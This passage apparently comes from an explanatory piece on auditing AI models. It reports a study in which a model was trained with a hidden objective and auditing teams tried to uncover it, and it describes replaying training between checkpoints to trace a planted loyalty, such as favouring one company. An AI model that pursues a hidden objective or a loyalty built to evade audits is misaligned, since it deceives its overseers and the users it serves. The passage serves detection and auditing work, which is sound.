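Access to more than a model's answers can help auditors find a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. But the researchers planted that objective as an exercise, and the result does not provide an error rate for audits of a model with a loyalty designed to survive them.

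Once an auditor has found a suspicious change, replay can help explain it. Suppose the example model starts to favour one company somewhere between two checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart. The auditor trains from the earlier checkpoint on the declared data. If the behaviour doesn't appear, something outside the record probably caused it, although the auditor should repeat the segment to rule out chance. If it does, the cause is in the declared data, the training method or the earlier checkpoint. The auditor can then replace suspect documents and train again, much as Banaei and colleagues did with their two runs. Each attempt would take about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/1,200 of the example's pretraining compute, so a developer could run dozens of attempts but couldn't test every document separately.
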